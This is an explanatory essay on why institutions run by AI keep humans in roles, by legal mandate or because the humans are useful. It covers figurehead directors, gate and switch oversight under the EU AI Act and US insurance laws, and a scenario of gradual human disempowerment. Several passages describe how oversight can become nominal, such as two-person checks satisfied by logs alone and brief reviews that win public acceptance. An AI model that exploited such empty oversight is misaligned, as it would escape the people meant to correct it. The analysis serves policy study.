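# Human roles kept by law and human roles kept because they are useful, in institutions run by AI

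## What does it mean to keep a human in a role that AI could fill?

AI systems can now do much of the work of people who hold office in companies, courts and governments. A person may still hold such an office, either because the law requires it or because whoever runs the institution benefits from having a person there. For example, UK law requires every company to have at least one director who is a "natural person", the legal term for a human being rather than, say, another company (Companies Act 2006, section 155, *Companies required to have at least one director*, 2021).

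Suppose a wholesaler has a single director. Her AI system reads the accounts, chooses the suppliers, sets the prices and drafts the contracts, and she signs them. She hasn't rejected anything in two years, and she no longer knows the trade well enough to propose an alternative.

*Can AI Run a Business?*, an article from the Institute of Directors, describes "Avery Jameson", an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) that is chief executive of a webshop for personalised AI art. The accounting firm KPMG and the University of Amsterdam created Avery for a five-year experiment on whether a company can operate with no human involvement. A British company run this way would still need a human director.

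The wholesaler's director has full formal authority (the legal power to make or approve a decision) but almost no effective influence (the ability to change the decision that results). Delegation alone does not cause this loss of influence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people who delegate a great deal to AI may still keep effective decision rights and the option of replacing the system. A director who accepts 99 recommendations in 100 has effective influence if she can recognise the hundredth as a mistake and stop it. Her influence therefore depends on what would happen if she objected, and how often she agrees is weak evidence of it.

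A figurehead is a person who holds an office and its formal powers while others make its decisions. The post is then an emptied role, meaning that its holder can no longer change the outcome. "Human in the loop", the usual name for an arrangement in which a person must take part in or approve an automated decision, covers both the alert director and the figurehead. Section 155 also covers both, because it concerns only who holds the post. It is a presence rule, meaning that a human in the post, or a human signature, satisfies it. A substance rule also requires that the human have the time, information and power to decide otherwise. Some readings of company law lean towards a substance rule. IT-Online, a South African news site, cites an argument from the University of Fort Hare that directors in South Africa may delegate their duties only to a natural or juristic person, and an AI system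 is neither.

### Required by law, or useful to those in charge

The controller is the owner, manager, ruler or, in some scenarios, AI system that decides how an institution runs and who works in it. Under mandated retention, the controller keeps a human in a role because a law, licence or regulator requires it. Under interest-driven retention, the controller has no legal duty to keep the human but does so because it benefits. The wholesaler's owner might keep the director only to comply with section 155, or might keep her even if the law didn't require it, because suppliers prefer to deal with a person.

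From outside, the two arrangements can look identical. Two hypothetical questions separate them:

- *Repeal:* if the legislature repealed the requirement tomorrow, would the human stay?
- *Usefulness:* if the role stopped being useful to the controller, would the human stay?

Economists who measure how exposed jobs are to AI have drawn a similar distinction. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) had three language models rate 99,157 small pieces of work from a US database of occupations. The models rated, among other things, whether a person keeps an advantage over AI, and one possible reason was "institutional authority". The instructions define this as cases where a human is required or strongly expected, under legal, regulatory, professional or social frameworks, for others to accept the result as valid. The constraint is hard where law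 or regulation makes a human the responsible decision-maker or signatory, as when a physician signs a diagnosis, a judge issues a ruling or an engineer stamps structural plans. It is soft where clients, patients or the public expect a human but no law requires one, as when a chief executive presents earnings to shareholders or a teacher leads a classroom discussion. The instructions also list an elected official casting a vote as soft, which seems wrong, since law normally determines who may vote in a legislature.

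Soft constraints are narrower than interest-driven retention, since a controller may also want a human for skill or physical work. It can also ignore public expectations if the public has no way to penalize it. The ratings also combine hard and soft constraints in one category, so they cannot be used to estimate how much human work would disappear if the legal requirements did.

Between them, the repeal and usefulness questions sort roles into four groups.

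| Role | Stays after repeal? | Stays if no longer useful? | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid safety monitor in a driverless taxi | No | Yes | Law only |
| Chief executive presenting earnings | Yes | No | Usefulness only |
| Doctor who signs a diagnosis and explains it to the patient | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Clerk who types figures into tax software | No | No | Neither |

The safety monitor example comes from a proposed Minneapolis ordinance that would put human monitors, paid at least the minimum wage, inside self-driving cars (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, September 2026). Waymo, the robotaxi company the proposal targets, already carries passengers elsewhere without a driver, so it would have little reason to keep paying monitors if the ordinance were passed and later repealed. By contrast, a clinic that wants to keep its patients would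 probably keep the doctor to deliver difficult news even if the law no longer required the doctor's signature, because patients generally want to hear such news from a person.

The reasons for keeping a human can differ between parts of the same job. Dominski and colleagues split the preparation of a tax return into six parts. One of their raters, the model Claude Haiku 4.5, judged that AI agents could gather the documents, compute the tax, enter the data and review the return to a professional standard without human help. Those four parts take up 80% of the time. Talking to the client (12%) and authorising the return (8%) stayed with the human. It seems that a human talks to the client because that is useful and authorises the return because the law requires it, while neither reason applies to data entry.

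That 20% is weak evidence about how long either part will last. The rater worked from a description of AI agents as unable to build trust or replace tasks that need a licence or legal authority. The rater also had instructions to judge by current legal frameworks, although institutional authority can shift if those frameworks change. So the example shows well how a job divides, but the durability of the human share was an assumption.

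Roles that neither law nor usefulness protects can disappear without dismissals. Dominski and colleagues compared the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026 and found no significant fall in total employment in the US occupations where AI exposure had risen most. But the number of workers under 30 in those occupations fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of added exposure, mostly in office and customer service work. Unemployment among those young workers did not rise, which fits reduced hiring of newcomers better than layoffs. They do not claim that AI caused the change. If it did, the clerk in the bottom row would keep her job until she retired, and her employer would not replace her.

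Two "no" answers can also describe a role that needs both supports at once. Suppose the controller weighs three quantities: *b*, the benefit of having the human there; *p*, the expected penalty for breaking the rule, which is the size of the penalty times the chance of incurring it; and *c*, the cost of the human, in wages and in slower decisions. A calculating controller keeps the human as long as

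*b* + *p* > *c*.

If the law is repealed, the human stays only if their usefulness, *b*, exceeds the cost of keeping them, *c*. If they stop being useful, they stay only if the expected penalty for removing them, *p*, exceeds *c*. With *b* = 6, *p* = 6 and *c* = 10, the human stays today because *b* + *p* exceeds *c*, but would go if either the law or their usefulness went. Competitive pressure, the losses a firm or state suffers when rivals drop a cost that it keeps, raises *c*. Many owners obey the law without making this calculation, and for them *p* is in effect very large. For a controller who does make it, the law enters the decision through *p*, which depends on whether someone else is willing to enforce the law.

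### Whose interest is behind the law?

A law that requires a human in a role depends on an enforcer, which is a regulator, inspector, court or legislature that makes the requirement effective. The requirement lasts only while people with power want to enforce it, so human roles kept by law also depend, indirectly, on someone's interest.

*Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (Hughes, 2026) reports that safety was a large part of the case for the proposal, but protecting human drivers' jobs was a larger part. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes Waymo's complete exclusion from the city to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions. Waymo was running much the same technology in ten other US cities at the time, but New York had a coalition strong enough to keep it out.

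In Argentina, President Javier Milei's government wanted to loosen the requirement for humans in companies. In May 2026 it sent Congress a new company law with a category for "non-human corporations", which AI agents could run and which would need no human shareholders. The government hoped to attract AI ventures that would prefer not to maintain a human board. The Next Web reported in July, in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), that even the most autonomous form in the draft needed a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. A month later, iProfesional reported in *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) that the original text allowed algorithms to take administrative decisions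 with no responsible human specified. The two accounts may be compatible, if the draft required humans to sign and to answer for debts but not to manage.

By August the government had changed course. After objections from several experts who addressed a Senate committee, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling bloc there, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them. She spoke of physical, human control, but also of a board with at least one competent *legal* person on it, and iProfesional wrote that "a natural or legal person" would have to answer for the company. If that wording survives, another company could fill the post. In late September the text was still a bill, and experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void. Within five months the government had argued for removing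 the human and then for restoring one, as the balance between investors and critics shifted.

The two kinds of retention are still distinct because they depend on different people's interests. In interest-driven retention, the controller itself wants to keep the human. A mandate can force a controller to keep a human it would rather remove, as long as drivers, voters or legislators outside the firm want the human there and have the power to require it.

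### Institutions that need people, and institutions that don't

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation, at the level of whole societies, of where those outsiders get the means to insist. They argue that economies and states broadly produce what people want for two reasons. People steer them through explicit controls, such as voting, choosing what to buy, boycotting and striking. Institutions also need human labour and thought to work at all, which gives people implicit influence over them. For example, officials apply rules with discretion, and soldiers can refuse orders. AI that replaces this work removes the implicit influence directly. It also weakens explicit controls, since a strike puts little pressure on an employer that can use machines instead. Their claim that states might stop needing their citizens extends the same reasoning.

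The implicit hold is interest-driven retention on the scale of a society, and people use explicit controls to obtain and defend mandates. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the two supports are less independent than the table suggests. The doctor has a "yes" in both columns, but both supports could weaken together if people in general lost the economic and political weight that comes from being needed. The clinic would have less reason to keep her, and the public would have less power to insist on her.

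This argument is about a future nobody has observed. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the importance of the implicit hold is hard to recognise because the hold has never been absent. The argument is hard to test for the same reason.

In their picture of government after such a change, politicians still ostensibly make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Citizens still vote, and humans nominally hold sovereignty. Like the wholesaler's director, the country then keeps all its formal authority but has little effective influence.

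So retention can fail through removal, where the human leaves and the role goes to a machine or disappears, or through emptying, where the human stays but decides nothing. Removal tends to leave traces, in a payroll or a repealed statute, but emptying leaves very few. An employment survey of the kind Dominski and colleagues use would count the wholesaler's director as employed both before and after she lost the ability to overrule her system. The repeal and usefulness questions don't detect the change either, because they cover only whether she stays. To detect it, someone has to ask whether she could still change a decision.

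This raises two larger questions. The first is whether human roles better withstand competitive pressure when the law requires them or when institutions keep them because they are useful. A role has failed if it is vacant, or if a person still holds it but it no longer has a real function. The second is what happens to the roles the law requires once the regulators, courts and legislatures that enforce the requirement rely on AI themselves.

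## Which human roles does the law require, and how do the rules work?

Some laws that require humans are much easier to satisfy with a figurehead than others, because they differ in what the human has to do. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, sorts the requirements into five kinds:

- *Who may act.* Occupational licences reserve an activity for people whom the government has approved. Rinehart considers this the strongest form of exclusion, because a machine can't qualify for the licence itself. About a fifth of all jobs go to people who need formal certification.
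- *Where humans must be present.* US freight trains must carry two crew members, while European countries have moved to one.
- *Who decides.* An AI system may summarise all the evidence, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis.
- *Who controls the machine.* A commercial airliner needs a pilot and a copilot, even though automated systems often fly it.
- *Who bears responsibility.* Corporate officers must certify regulatory filings, and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities) must supervise their trading algorithms.

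An official can check a licence or a staffing level without examining any decision. North Carolina allows only licence holders to do surveying, and a federal district court upheld the state's restriction on drone operators, whose maps and models counted as unlicensed surveying. Rhode Island requires grocery stores with self-checkouts to keep "a minimum of one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts operating". An inspector can enforce this by counting the checkouts of each kind, and a store complies even if the cashier serves no customers.

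Rules about who decides, who controls the machine and who is responsible for it are harder to check, because a person can hold one of these roles without contributing anything.

### Gates and switches

The term "human in the loop" covers two different positions, which *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes by the human's causal role in the decision. Under constitutive involvement, the process can't produce a decision without the human's contribution. Under corrective involvement, the process produces decisions by default, and the human can block, change or override them.

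Suppose a bank's AI system assesses loan applications. The loan officer is a gate if no answer goes out until the officer approves it, and a switch if the system sends its answer after ten minutes unless the officer objects.

A compulsory sign-off counts as a gate, however routine it has become. The wholesaler's director is therefore a gate for every contract she signs, although she has almost no effective influence. Baum and Laux make the same point about someone who must click "approve" each time for the process to continue, but who never exercises judgement and so isn't overseeing anything.

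They use the distinction to compare two European laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which most naturally means there must be a gate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight, which they classify as a switch with the extra conditions that the overseer must be prepared and able to intervene. They argue that a good switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

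That seems right about the quality of decisions, but the two positions also differ in what happens when they are vacant. If the loan officer at the gate resigns, lending stops and the bank notices the same day. The system keeps lending if the officer at the switch resigns, so the bank may not notice for months. A gate is harder to leave vacant, but the bank has a reason to hurry the officer there because every pause delays a loan.

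The law may also require a human only after the decision has taken effect. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Schwemer and Koivisto give the example of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A platform may remove a post automatically, but it must have qualified staff to handle any complaint. The scholars doubt that this is enough to undo the harm of a wrongful removal.

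| Law | Human's position | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Gate, with exceptions | The decision may not take effect |
| AI Act, Article 14, in general | Switch | The system's output stands |
| AI Act, Article 14, remote biometric identification | Gate with two people | The user may not act on the match |
| Digital Services Act, complaints | Switch, after the event | The removal stands |
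| Washington State's insurance law | Gate, for denials only | The insurer can't refuse treatment as medically unnecessary |
| UK Companies Act, section 155 | Neither | The company carries on |

### Overseeing high-risk AI in the EU

Article 14 applies to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, including AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as biometric identification and the administration of justice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products, so they are not yet binding.

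The first duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things that the overseer must be able to do:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
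2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build these measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

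Of the laws in the table, the AI Act comes closest to a substance rule. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, objects that laws of this kind mandate the presence of oversight but fail to make the capacity for it work in practice. That is slightly unfair to the AI Act, which does list capacities, though only "as appropriate and proportionate". But a substance rule also needs to give the human time, and neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of decisions per overseer. An overseer who has authority and training but must review four thousand cases a day might satisfy the wording and still be unable to catch a mistake. Schwemer and Koivisto add that the listed tasks require almost superhuman abilities.

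The rule for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance, is stricter. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, whereas the article's other provisions let people intervene but don't require their approval first. However, EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

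The main record is the log that the system generates automatically, which the deployer must keep for at least six months. Recital 73 of the Act, in a copy published by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, suggests that for the two-person check it could be enough for the system to log both confirmations. The operator can be one of the two people. A log like this proves that two people confirmed the match, but not that either of them looked at the faces.

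National market surveillance authorities do most of the checking. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, takes over in some cases, mainly where one company makes both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it. Its officials may enter premises, copy records, demand access to the AI system and ask staff for explanations. Questioning staff is probably the best way to find a figurehead, because an overseer who can't explain why she accepted last week's outputs is exposed as one. But if an organisation only uses such a system, the Office's exclusive powers cover it only when it belongs to the same group as the provider.

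*Chapter XII* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets fines for breaches by providers or deployers of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €60 million. For small firms the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €300,000. Each member state decides how far fines apply to its own public bodies, so a ministry or court with a figurehead overseer might pay nothing.

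Even with fines this large, the expected penalty (*p* in the earlier inequality) may be small for an overseer who is present but decides nothing, because the logs would look much the same if the overseer did make decisions.

### Directors who must be human

Section 155 of the UK Companies Act requires a company to have a human director from the time it comes into existence, whether or not it uses AI. Unlike Article 14, it sets no standard for what the human must be able to do, so a company can comply by appointing a figurehead. No decision has to pass through the human director, so section 155 creates neither a gate nor a switch. The public register of directors serves as proof of compliance. If a company has no human director, the government can order it to appoint one under section 156, and ignoring the order is an offence punishable by a fine.

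*AI, Boardrooms and the Law* (2026), by the international law firm Freshfields, states that most jurisdictions still require human directors and officers. Most European jurisdictions also forbid a company to transfer management authority to an AI system. The AI may analyse data, advise the board or attend as a non-voting observer, but people must make the final decision.

German law offers a way to test whether it does. Under four principles from the Federal Court of Justice's ISION case, a director who relies on a human expert must choose the expert carefully, define the task clearly, check that the advice is plausible and assess it independently. Some German-language scholars would apply these principles to AI as well. The wholesaler's director would not meet them, because she no longer knows the trade well enough to judge whether a price is plausible.

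But Freshfields also says that where AI becomes standard in a sector, a board that ignores it may breach its duties by deciding on inferior information. A careful director could then have a duty both to consult the system and to be able to reject its advice. Doing both will become harder as the system improves, because a director will need a very good explanation for overruling a system that is right far more often than she is.

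Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, argues that US corporate law should drop the requirement that directors be human and let companies choose humans, organisations or AI systems as directors. His reasons are that AI directors could bring benefits that human directors can't, that the usual justifications for the requirement fail, and that a choice would fit American ideals better. He contrasts the requirement with freedom of contract and thinks the legal change would be simple.

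Accountability seems the hardest to dismiss of the usual reasons for requiring human directors. A court can fine a human director, ban her from running companies or, for some offences, imprison her, and she can adjust her conduct to avoid these penalties. It is unclear what would deter an AI director in the same way. But the threat of punishment works only if the director can prevent the misconduct. Punishing a figurehead for a decision she couldn't have stopped does little to improve later decisions, though it may make people reluctant to take the job. Accountability is therefore a stronger reason to require that directors have real influence than to require that they be human.

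Under Daeenabi's proposal, the law would no longer require companies to have human directors. A company would keep its human directors if its shareholders, lenders or customers valued them, and some surely would. Freshfields thinks European law is unlikely to allow AI directors soon.

### Clinicians who must make or review insurance decisions

US health insurers often decide before treatment whether to pay for it, which is called prior authorisation, and they also review claims afterwards. A review of whether care is medically necessary is usually called "utilization review", according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

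Many states now restrict AI in these decisions. According to KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*, Illinois and California passed laws in 2024, and at least four more states followed in 2025, despite President Trump's opposition to state regulation of AI. Rinehart counts seven new laws in the past year.

Most of these laws require human involvement when the insurer wants to deny, delay or reduce care, or to pay less for it. AI can often approve a request by itself. According to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, Iowa's law lets an algorithm carry out the initial review but forbids using it as the sole basis for a denial. Where only denials need a clinician, denying a request takes some of a professional's time, while approving one takes almost no effort. This slightly favours the patient even if the clinician never disagrees with the algorithm.

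The laws use three main formulas, and they don't demand the same thing.

*AI may not be the sole basis.* Nebraska's law takes this form, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). It is the weakest of the three forms because an insurer could argue that any human contribution, however small, means AI was not the sole basis.

RISE's *AI health insurance laws* reports that in Washington, only licensed physicians or other health professionals may refuse a health insurance request on grounds of medical necessity. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* adds that the reviewer must evaluate the patient's clinical history, the treating provider's recommendations and the individual circumstances.

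*AI may not take part in the denial.* Texas forbids an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", as quoted by the American Medical Association. Insurers may still use AI for administrative support and fraud detection. The boundary will be hard to draw. If a doctor denies a request after reading an AI summary of the file, the summary may have determined the decision, but the insurer could call it administrative support.

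Similar rules cover "downcoding", where the insurer pays a claim under a cheaper billing code than the one the doctor submitted. From 2028, one of the laws on Becker's list requires a person to "make or review" every such decision. That person is a gate only if they make the decision themselves or review it before the lower payment takes effect.

States also require different records. Iowa requires a written explanation of each denial, with its reasons and criteria. The National Law Review notes that the insurer's reviewing organisation must also attest to the reviewer's qualifications, but only to the provider who made the request, not to the patient. Under an act of the Colorado General Assembly, companies must disclose where in the process they use AI, the reviewer's qualifications, whether a human must approve a denial and how they keep audit records. According to the law firm Holland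 & Knight (2026), Alabama requires insurers to certify every year that they periodically monitor their AI for accuracy and that it doesn't discriminate.

These documents can show that a qualified person signed the denial and that the record includes a written explanation, but not that the person opened the file. An AI system could draft the explanation as easily as the denial.

State insurance departments check compliance. The Texas commissioner can audit and inspect insurers' tools, and Maryland requires insurers to open theirs to the state. Maryland also checks results by requiring insurers to report their adverse decisions every quarter, and its commissioner can investigate a significant rise. This check is harder to pass by having a doctor sign denials without reviewing them, because a surge in denials shows up either way. But it would miss an insurer whose denials had always been too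 high. The penalty for a breach depends on each state's insurance code, but an insurer weighing the risk will care at least as much about whether an auditor can tell a real review from a signature.

### What is the human for?

Lawmakers usually have more than one reason for requiring a human. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine functions that a human might serve in an automated decision. The last column below shows how the definition of a figurehead applies to each.

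| Function | What the human is there to do | Can a figurehead do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catch wrong, ill-fitting or biased decisions | No |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | No |
| Justification | Give reasons that people can accept or contest | In appearance only |
| Dignity | Spare people from judgement by a machine alone | Disputed |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Partly |
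| Stand-in | Signal that someone has dealt with the risk | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Yes, if signing takes time |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Yes |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Yes |

Article 14's stated purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The human's role is mainly to correct errors, and the stop button is there for resilience. Crootof and colleagues suggest that the human check on facial recognition may also reflect worries about bias, since such systems have made more mistakes with Black women than with white men. The requirement for human directors is mostly about accountability.

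The insurance laws serve several functions. Macasero (2025), in *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*, reports that Californian insurers had denied about a quarter of claims the year before. Public anger had grown, and critics said the insurers' decisions lacked human empathy. The bill's sponsor cited more than 49 million denied claims nationwide in 2021. The complaint about empathy concerns dignity, and the number of denials suggests a need for correction. Rules that require the reviewer to consider the patient's own history also serve correction, and Iowa's written explanations serve justification. But the number of denials doesn't show that algorithms were at fault, because if an insurer's policy is too strict, a doctor who applies it faithfully will deny the same claims.

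Michigan provides some evidence that human review can correct errors but still leave many. The state's unemployment agency used an automated system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of review exactly. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a human in every fraud finding, but if the audit's error rate for reviewed cases held, more than two in five accusations could still be wrong.

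When a human is there to help justify a decision, the appearance of human involvement may be enough to change how people react. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate as AI's part in them grew, although where the data came from mattered much more. A human name on a decision could therefore make it more acceptable without making it better. On dignity, some think a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. Others think people need someone who will listen to them and can change the outcome, which a figurehead can't do.

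Crootof and colleagues warn that lawmakers rarely specify which of these functions they want. They call a common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that a machine lacks context or empathy, notes that people have both, and adds a person. But the person has to work under the machine's time pressure and through its interface, and may lose the strengths they were included for. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins. They recommend regulating the human and the machine as one system, as US rules for railways and nuclear reactors already do to some extent. They don't conclude that the humans should be removed.

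Unless the law states a role's purpose, nobody can tell whether the human has improved anything, or whether the role has failed when the person in it does almost nothing. A doctor who signs every denial without reading it has failed if the law put her there to correct mistakes, though she still slows denials down a little. The Rhode Island cashier with no customers fulfills the law's aim if that aim was to preserve her job. If the aim was to help shoppers who struggle with the self-checkout machines, her success depends on whether she is allowed to leave the till.

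## Why would an AI-run organisation keep a human without being told to?

A controller with no legal duty to keep a human may still want one for four reasons. People may comply more readily with a decision that a human announces, and customers may prefer to deal with a person. A human can take the blame when something goes wrong. A human can also open accounts, sign papers and appear in person, which software can't. Each of these adds to *b*, the benefit of having the human. The reasons differ in how much effective influence the human needs, and in what would make the controller stop wanting one.

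### Acceptance

A court or tax office handles too many cases to impose every decision by force, so it relies on most people complying willingly. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on earlier research to argue that people comply with legal rules mainly because of how they feel the authorities have treated them or those close to them. If people feel that a machine treats them worse, an automated office will face more appeals and evasion and have to do more enforcement. Having a human deal with the public on the machine's behalf might prevent some of this.

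In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether people see machines as less fair. In September 2020 they gave each of 1,710 Americans one of three stories about a man who loses his case: an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera, a court denies him bail on a drugs charge, or he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was either an experienced human or an advanced algorithm. The stories also varied in whether the man had a hearing and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.466 points less fair on average, although the stories presented both decision-makers as highly competent. When the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people in March 2021, the gap was 0.578 points.

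Better procedure could make up for this modest gap. In the bail experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.287 points and understandable reasoning raised it by 0.295, with no clear difference in these effects between human and algorithm. An algorithm that offered both, for a total gain of 0.582, would therefore score about as well as a human judge who offered neither. The belief that the algorithm was less accurate accounted for an estimated 29% of the gap, and the belief that it was less thorough for about another 27%. Having a chance to voice one's arguments accounted for only 2%. These percentages rest on strong assumptions that nobody can check directly, but if they are roughly right, much of the human's advantage would disappear once people came to think of AI as accurate and thorough.

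Newer experiments also test the arrangement an AI-run institution would be most likely to use, in which a human reviews the algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Adding a human closed the gap in perceived fairness, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among 264 people, who rated AI judges as significantly less fair than human judges and rated mixed decisions much like human ones. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference between mixed and human decisions, so the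 larger study is the stronger evidence.

A controller doesn't have to hide how little the human does. In the study described in the abstract of an earlier version, Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), participants read about a judge who carried out either a thorough review or a brief one. The brief review closed the fairness gap completely. The researchers warn of "human-washing", where nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A controller could also take the result as a reason to spend less on review, since a brief review wins as much acceptance as a thorough one.

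The participants were judging a stranger's case, though, and nobody measured whether they would obey a ruling. Someone who learns that a judge spent ten seconds on their own sentence may be less forgiving than someone who reads about such a case in a survey.

A human can also make a decision less acceptable. *Power in the Loop*, a conference paper from August 2026, examines China's Health Code, which used algorithmic risk scores and officials' discretion to decide who had to quarantine during the COVID-19 pandemic. When respondents were confident that they posed no risk, they were less likely to call a quarantine decision reasonable if a human official had taken part than if a big-data model had decided alone. Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration were especially likely to see full automation as more legitimate, perhaps because they expected officials to discriminate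 against them. Communist Party members leaned the other way. So keeping a human helps the controller gain acceptance only from people who expect a human to treat them better than a machine would.

Familiarity with AI doesn't necessarily weaken the preference for humans. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of about 1,500 Swiss residents each, one in early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and one in the summer of 2023. Support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. But the second survey is more than three years old, and people have since had far more experience with much better systems.

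AI that explains its decisions well could weaken this motive more directly. In *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested different kinds of reasons on 4,250 participants in three public decision-making scenarios. Giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, but sufficiently individual reasons helped automated decisions more and removed most of the gap in perceived fairness. Writing each person a tailored explanation costs far less with a language model than with a human official. An agency that kept a human only to make its decisions more acceptable might therefore find that individual explanations from the AI achieve the same acceptance.

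### Blame

Suppose the wholesaler's AI system buys a batch of unsafe toys and the director signs the contract, as she does every contract. If children are hurt, the owner can apologise, dismiss her so that the public sees someone punished, appoint a replacement and keep using the system as before.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this role. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person in a moral crumple zone absorbs responsibility for what an automated system did, even though they had limited control over it. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that this protects the technological system itself.

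In 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when it entered a storm over the Atlantic. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died. *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (Work in Progress, 2017) describes what investigators could reconstruct from the flight recorders two years later. A relatively benign initial problem became a catastrophe because of how the pilots and the aircraft's technology interacted. Calling this "pilot error" blames the crew for the whole interaction and leaves out the designers who built a system that handed over control at the worst moment, and the airline whose pilots had little practice at taking over.

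The pilots weren't figureheads, because they had the controls and could have saved the plane. The case therefore shows that people can blame the nearest human when responsibility is shared, but it doesn't show that they would blame someone with no power just as readily. Still, observers rarely know how much control a person had, because they see only a pilot in a cockpit or a signature on a contract.

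The controller therefore needs the human to look influential, but real influence could make her worse at absorbing blame. A director who can reject contracts will sometimes reject profitable ones, and if she writes down her objections, she leaves evidence that the fault was not hers.

A person can take on only so much liability. If the injured children's families win £50 million, a director whose only asset is a £400,000 house can pay less than 1% of it. She is more useful as a target for anger and for personal punishments that a company can't serve, such as a ban or a prison sentence. Catalini, Hui and Wu discuss a more formal service, liability underwriting, in which people are paid to accept liability for AI's work. Blaming a director also becomes less effective with repetition, since after the third dismissal people will start to ask about the system. Lawmakers can end the practice sooner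 by making the organisation itself pay, as the EU does with its fines for providers and deployers of high-risk AI. An owner gains much less from having someone to blame if the fine is the same whoever signed the contract.

### Customer preference

Some customers want a human for the human's own sake. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call the resulting work "nostalgic jobs", in which employers hire people merely because they are human, even though machines could do the work better and more cheaply. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. They argue that such jobs will last only if three assumptions hold:

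1. *Customers can tell the difference.* A robot priest with a deep understanding of the human mind might pass as human, and could even make small mistakes on purpose to avoid giving itself away.
2. *Customers still prefer the human when the machine's record is as good or better.* Artificial judges might be both more accurate and more humane than human ones, and it could come to seem "brutish" to insist on the inferior service.
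3. *People can afford it.* They need enough income, from wages or from capital, to pay other people for their services.

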